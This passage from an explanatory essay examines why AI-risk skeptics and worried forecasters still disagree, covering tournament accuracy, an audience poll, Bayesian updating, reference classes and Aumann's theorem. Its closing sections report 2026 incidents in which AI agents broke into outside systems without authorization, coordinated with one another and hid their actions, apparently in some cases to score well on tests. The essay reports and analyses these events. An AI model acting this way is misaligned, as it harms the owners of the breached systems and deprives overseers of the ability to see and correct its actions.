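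This suggests that much of the original disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe before 2100, rather than whether it ever could. However, the organizers lengthened the period and broadened the outcome at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from each change. Broadening the outcome within this century helped only a little. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%. The longer period probably explains more, as the tournament's answers about 2200 also suggest. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a thousand years ahead, and people may give fairly similar answers about the year 3000 just because they feel they know nothing about it.

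The difference in dates still matters for what people should do now. Someone who expects the danger in 2045 will want much more urgent action than someone who expects it in 2450 and can hope that many generations of engineers will work on it first. Yet some skeptics also wanted action. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. In the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

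Rosenberg and colleagues also traced part of the dispute to deeper differences in outlook, including how far people trust long theoretical arguments.

### Whose forecasts came true?

If one side has better judgment, the other side is partly to blame for the failure to agree. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that an argument is probably not good enough if it cannot sway intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader added that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while safety researchers had much more at stake.

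By the middle of 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had improved faster than either group expected, but the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
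|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. An observer who initially trusted both groups equally about AI progress should have favored the experts by almost four to one after that result alone. The other three results also support the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because one mistake about the pace of progress could have caused all four errors.

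The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen.

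The check doesn't settle who is right about existential risk either. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with danger. Someone can correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether it will seek power.

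Still, the results weaken the argument that the concerned should defer to superforecasters because of their track records. Those records come mostly from questions about politics and economics over a year or two, and AI progress surprised the superforecasters more often than it surprised the experts. The results also weaken the opposite argument, that experts deserve deference on everything about AI's future. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple formulas that extended the current trend or assumed nothing would change.

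### Newcomers are easier to persuade

People who have thought less about AI risk may be easier to persuade than the participants in these studies. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

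*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up. The change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
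| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew more were not noticeably more or less worried than the others, but afterward they were less worried than the others. The simplest explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the better-informed had already taken them into account. That would also help explain why experts in the institute's two studies changed their views so little despite spending far longer on the question.

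There are several reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. The "experts" were self-described, and the −4 comes from just two of them. The audience was self-selected, and respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They also chose from broad ranges, so someone who moved up one range near the middle counted as having moved 20 points. Newcomers may have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares polled people immediately after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a month.

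Soares also co-wrote the study and was its only guest speaker. A persuasive skeptic might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. If so, the first good case people hear could strongly influence which side they join, and later arguments would have less effect. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign which side newcomers hear first, then let them hear the other and ask for their estimates again some months later.

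## Why has new evidence not brought them together?

Two people can see the same evidence, judge it in the same way, and end up further apart than before. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising an estimate, shows how. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a 20% chance becomes odds of 1:4. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

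new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a skeptic puts the existential risk from AI at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

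More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together, but the gap would get worse first:

| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% | 84 |
| 3 | 11% | 97% | 86 |
| 4 | 38% | 99.4% | 61 |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% | 24 |

The concerned person's odds are about 250 times the skeptic's in every row. Their probabilities converge at the bottom of the table only because both are close to certain. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap much faster. A single discovery five times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not would take the concerned person from 20% to about 5%, leaving the two less than five percentage points apart.

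At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Moving from the first estimate to the second takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of five each would fall short (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), and four would be more than enough. The ratios can be multiplied this way only if the pieces are independent, so ten newspaper articles about the same accident are not much stronger evidence than one.

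The two people may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI under test breaks into another company's computers. A concerned person might think this was 90% likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 18% likely if it isn't, which gives a ratio of five. A skeptic might think that careless companies made the break-in 90% likely either way. His ratio is one, so he should stay at 0.1%.

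### Where the starting estimates come from

People's priors, the estimates they held before the evidence arrived, seem to depend largely on their reference class, the set of past cases they compare AI with. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics in its study tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. For example, large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

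In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They draw lessons from electricity and the internet instead.

The choice of reference class can produce almost any estimate. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has never happened in n opportunities, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens at the next one is 1/(n + 2). Someone who counts 998 earlier inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, gets 0.1%. Someone who counts only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because they think nothing else was dangerous enough, gets 20%. The rule is too crude for a real forecast, but it gives both the skeptic's prior and the concerned person's, depending only on what they count.

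Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but that record is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that had come true. Smaller disasters are a fairer test, because people survive them and can compare them with the warnings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on long experience of criticizing environmental alarms to argue that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. That is a reasonable lesson about climate change and nuclear power, but whether it applies to AI depends on whether AI is the same kind of risk, and the article claims no special knowledge of AI.

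One way to justify a reference class is to ask what caused the outcome in the earlier cases and whether the new case shares that cause. Mammoths died out at least partly because people hunted them, which people could do because they could plan, whereas electricity can't plan. The mammoths are a better comparison if advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, and electricity is better if AI will be a tool. So the choice of reference class often depends on whether someone already expects AI to be a tool or an agent, and we can't use it to settle that disagreement.

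The comparison with species has weaknesses too. People design AI systems, test them, and decide which ones to keep, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Humans are also the only example of a species this intelligent, and many animals have survived us. Cattle have done well in numbers, with more than a billion alive today, but they have no power over their own future, a lack of power that would count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to people.

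The lack of a fitting reference class doesn't show that the risk is small. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would rank extinction by AI with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow and wipe us out. A reader of Richard Hanania’s Newsletter used aliens to argue the opposite. If astronomers spotted a starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth, nobody would have any past cases to go on, but it would be foolish to conclude that the ship was harmless. Kaplan's aliens are unlikely because nobody has seen any sign of them, whereas people concerned about AI think we have already seen signs of the danger.

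### How far to trust a theory

Because existential risk from advanced AI has no close precedent, people concerned about it have to rely more on theory. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting.

This difference could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50% if the theoretical case for concern is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. One thinks there is a 1% chance that an argument of this kind is sound, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance:

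1% × 50% + 99% × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

50% × 50% + 50% × 0.1% ≈ 25%

They could agree about every step and still give estimates that differ by a factor of about 40, because one of them expects long arguments to contain undiscovered mistakes. This doubt is separate from the multiple-stage fallacy, which concerns how people estimate the steps they can see.

Readers of the institute's summary argued about which side was right. One suggested that the concerned may rely on theory out of necessity rather than taste. Nobody has ever built AGI, or a cheap and easily copied technology that killed more than a million people, so skeptics can point to history, this reader argued, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader agreed but said this didn't help the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason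 for making them. He gave the example of academic philosophy, which is full of plausible arguments that convince their authors but never win over the profession.

Theory has sometimes correctly predicted things without precedent. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy, five years before anyone discovered fission. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine" at about the same time. But the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is longer than Szilard's short argument, which physicists could test in a laboratory once they had the right element. No experiment can safely test the last steps of the argument about AI.

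A third reader raised the possibility of special pleading. If people concerned about AI risk trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, they may just be attached to this argument. They would be consistent if they trusted such arguments on every subject, though they could still be wrong. The institute would like to find out whether the difference appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theory make better or worse forecasts.

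### Are these probabilities good for anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to arrive at a probability. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but they think no past events are similar enough. Another is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, and they argue that nobody has shown any skill at judging the probability of events this rare. They also think a democratic government must give people reasons they can reasonably accept for restricting their freedom, and that a stranger's guess is not such a reason.

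Forecasts of existential risk are hard to check. If there were 100 independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 37% chance of no disaster. So even a hundred comparable cases might not show whether a forecaster who said 1% was better than one who said 0.01%. AI is a single case, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

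Many journalists share this view. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". But it is hard to say only that we don't know. Big Technology also warns that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely. Even Véliz, in a passage reported by The Irish Times, calls us clueless but also writes that superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more worried forecasters, which we couldn't know if we were truly clueless.

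Governments also have to judge the risk when they choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty, and they warn that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Whether that harm is worth risking depends on how likely AI is to be normal. A legislator who rejects every published p(doom) estimate and votes against a pause is still acting as if the risk is fairly low.

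Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of agreement is itself a bad sign. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about what a machine will do. An immature field is usually safe. Physicists could not have built a nuclear bomb while they were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, because building one required them to understand those properties. But AI companies can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work. This is a good reason not to be comforted by disagreement, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, since experts could also disagree about an immature technology that was harmless.

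In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. Asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that answer doesn't show that you have seen only half the die.

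Lohn shows that skeptics and the concerned could in principle agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. He calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. The last column below adds a different method, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
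|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 50% |

In this example, the skeptics think they have strong evidence that AI is safe, while the concerned think nobody knows much either way. Some real people may differ in this way, and the difference would not be visible in a single number. But the example's numbers are invented, and changing the method shrinks the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of two. Lohn himself suspects that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would report more evidence for catastrophe than the skeptics would, because the concerned were swayed by the history of other species.

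His method also has the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised, because experts have to guess how strong the evidence is, just as they guess at probabilities. Lohn concedes this, and also that different ways of combining experts' answers can give strange results. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If neither has any evidence against it, Lohn's combined figure is 32%. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it, a common method gives about 4%. His two extra questions are more useful than his arithmetic, because they would show whether someone who says 25% has a strong argument or just doesn't know.

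### Can reasonable people agree to disagree?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disputes like this one. If two rational people have the same prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

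Rational people who share their estimates don't necessarily meet in the middle. For example, two doctors might both think there is a 50% chance that a patient has a certain disease. Each runs a different test and gets a result four times as likely with the disease as without it, so both move to 80%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's result was. Both then multiply their odds by four again and reach 94%. If the second result had been equally strong evidence against the disease, both would have ended at 50%.

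Skeptics and the concerned don't meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. They start from different priors, and with different priors even perfect reasoners who shared all their evidence could disagree forever. Their estimates are also not common knowledge in Aumann's sense. Participants in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's numbers, but the theorem also requires each person to take for granted that the other reasons perfectly. A skeptic who suspects that a safety researcher reached 20% through motivated reasoning won't trust that estimate the way a doctor trusts a colleague's test result. In public debate, people often don't know which outcome or date the other side's number refers to.

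The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, doubts that people can excuse a disagreement just by saying they have different priors. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he argued that rational people can keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. If twins learned that a coin toss at birth had made one an optimist and the other a pessimist, neither would have any reason to prefer his own outlook, because the coin toss had nothing to do with what the world is like. To keep his prior, a person has to believe that its source was a better guide to the truth than the source of the other person's prior.

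Each side in the AI debate can claim that its experience makes its judgment more reliable. A superforecaster can say that years of scored predictions taught him how rarely the world changes suddenly, and a safety researcher can say that years of working with AI taught her what it might do. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with how worried people were, so the results give neither claim much support. Many people probably owe their view partly to luck, such as which friends they made at university. If Hanson is right, anyone who admits this should move some way toward the other side. Hinton did something similar when he lowered his public estimate of the risk.

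In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin wrote that argument cannot resolve some disputes. He thought people can argue productively only if they share a background of beliefs and ways of settling questions. When they disagree about that background, giving reasons doesn't help, and they can only try other kinds of persuasion. Fogelin called these disagreements deep, and his examples included abortion. He did not count every fierce or lasting dispute as deep, since stubbornness or poor information can also keep people from agreeing.

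The dispute about AI fits this description only in part. The closest fit is the doubt that theory can count as evidence at all. Someone who strictly applies Khlaaf's rule, that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove, won't be persuaded by a theory about superintelligence, however detailed the argument for it. Even then, the two sides can discuss forecasts. If anyone is alive in 2031, the forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 will have been wrong. A forecast with no date is harder to disprove, but it can still imply that some events in the meantime are more likely than others.

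The other evidence counts against a deep disagreement. Skeptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration both used probabilities, expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, and gave similar estimates of severe harm over a thousand years. They also agreed that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would matter. Fogelin's theory would be more convincing if the two sides could not say what might change their minds.

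### What each side made of the summer of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that skeptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their estimates if real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities confirmed the theory. Something close to such a demonstration came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies accessed outside systems without authorization. In the largest incident, the agents coordinated with each other and tried to hide what they had done.

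To people worried about existential risk, this looked like the theory coming true. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the largest incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she was also unsure that people would get another warning this clear before it was too late, because future agents might be better at hiding.

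Other people saw careless engineering. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the incidents to removing a car's seatbelts and airbags before a crash test, then concluding from the damage that cars are unsafe. He adds that the dangers of new technologies usually show up quickly, as they did with cars, railways and aircraft, which he takes as another reason for optimism. The crash-test comparison is weaker because the agents got into real companies' systems, which is more like running the test on a public road. And a danger that depends on AI becoming much more capable than people wouldn't show up quickly.

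Writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still think there is reason for concern. Their point about volition doesn't rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't think AI needs feelings or free will to be dangerous. An agent that breaks into a company because doing so helps it score well on a test is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, whether or not it has a will.

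In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor try to combine the two readings. They agree with security experts that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the largest incident. But they don't think the problem is solved, because people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

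Marcus (2026) disputes a different part of the case for concern in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, posted on September 10, 2026. He denies that machines are trying to take over the world, now or anytime soon. Even if they were, and were superintelligent, he argues that someone would still have to explain how they would kill everyone. He says he has never seen anyone do this well, and he thinks people who worry about extinction underestimate humans and know almost nothing about how wars work.

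Lab staff who spoke to the BBC were also unconvinced by the warnings that Coxon's resignation set off. According to the Albanian news site Mesazhi, some responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. These people were commenting on talk of extinction, not on the incidents, so their remarks don't show how much weight they gave to what the agents had done.

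A skeptic can accept the concerned reading of the incidents and still change his estimate of the risk very little. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will seek power against people's wishes, and a 1% chance that they would succeed if they did, so he puts the risk at 0.1%. If the incidents convince him that the first chance is 50%, his estimate rises to 0.5%, and even if he becomes certain that AI systems will seek power, it rises only to 1%. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' most important cruxes included new lethal technologies as well as harmful power-seeking by AI, and the incidents had little bearing on whether AI could kill people on a large scale.

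### Has any skeptic changed his estimate?

No well-known skeptic seems to have published a higher estimate because of the incidents. Marcus's position has hardly moved in three years. In The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he said the existential threat might currently be "overblown". In September 2026 he called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies. He was milder in another reaction to Coxon's warning, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, where he disagreed mainly about timing and found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the labs plausible. Kaplan made his comparison with aliens when Mounk asked him about the incidents.

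Narayanan and Kapoor have moved the most visibly, and they say new evidence changed their views on AI safety. In 2025 they argued that keeping AI under control would not require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They still don't call for drastic policies, but they now think investment in better control methods is necessary. Because they have never given a probability of catastrophe, nobody can say whether theirs has gone up.

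People concerned about AI risk have also held on to their views when events seemed to go against them. After an earlier run of disappointing news about AI progress, MIT Technology Review asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio, whether they had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that they remained deeply committed to their cause. However, people on either side can move their estimates of the risk toward the other side's without changing their minds about whether the cause is worthwhile.

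Public statements are a poor way to detect such changes. A skeptic who privately went from 0.1% to 0.5% would have responded to the evidence about as much as a concerned person who went from 20% to 56%, but he would still tell a reporter that AI is very unlikely to kill us all. Survey evidence is also limited, because the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey about catastrophes closed in June, before the largest incident, and nobody appears to have asked the skeptics from the institute's 2023 study for new numbers.
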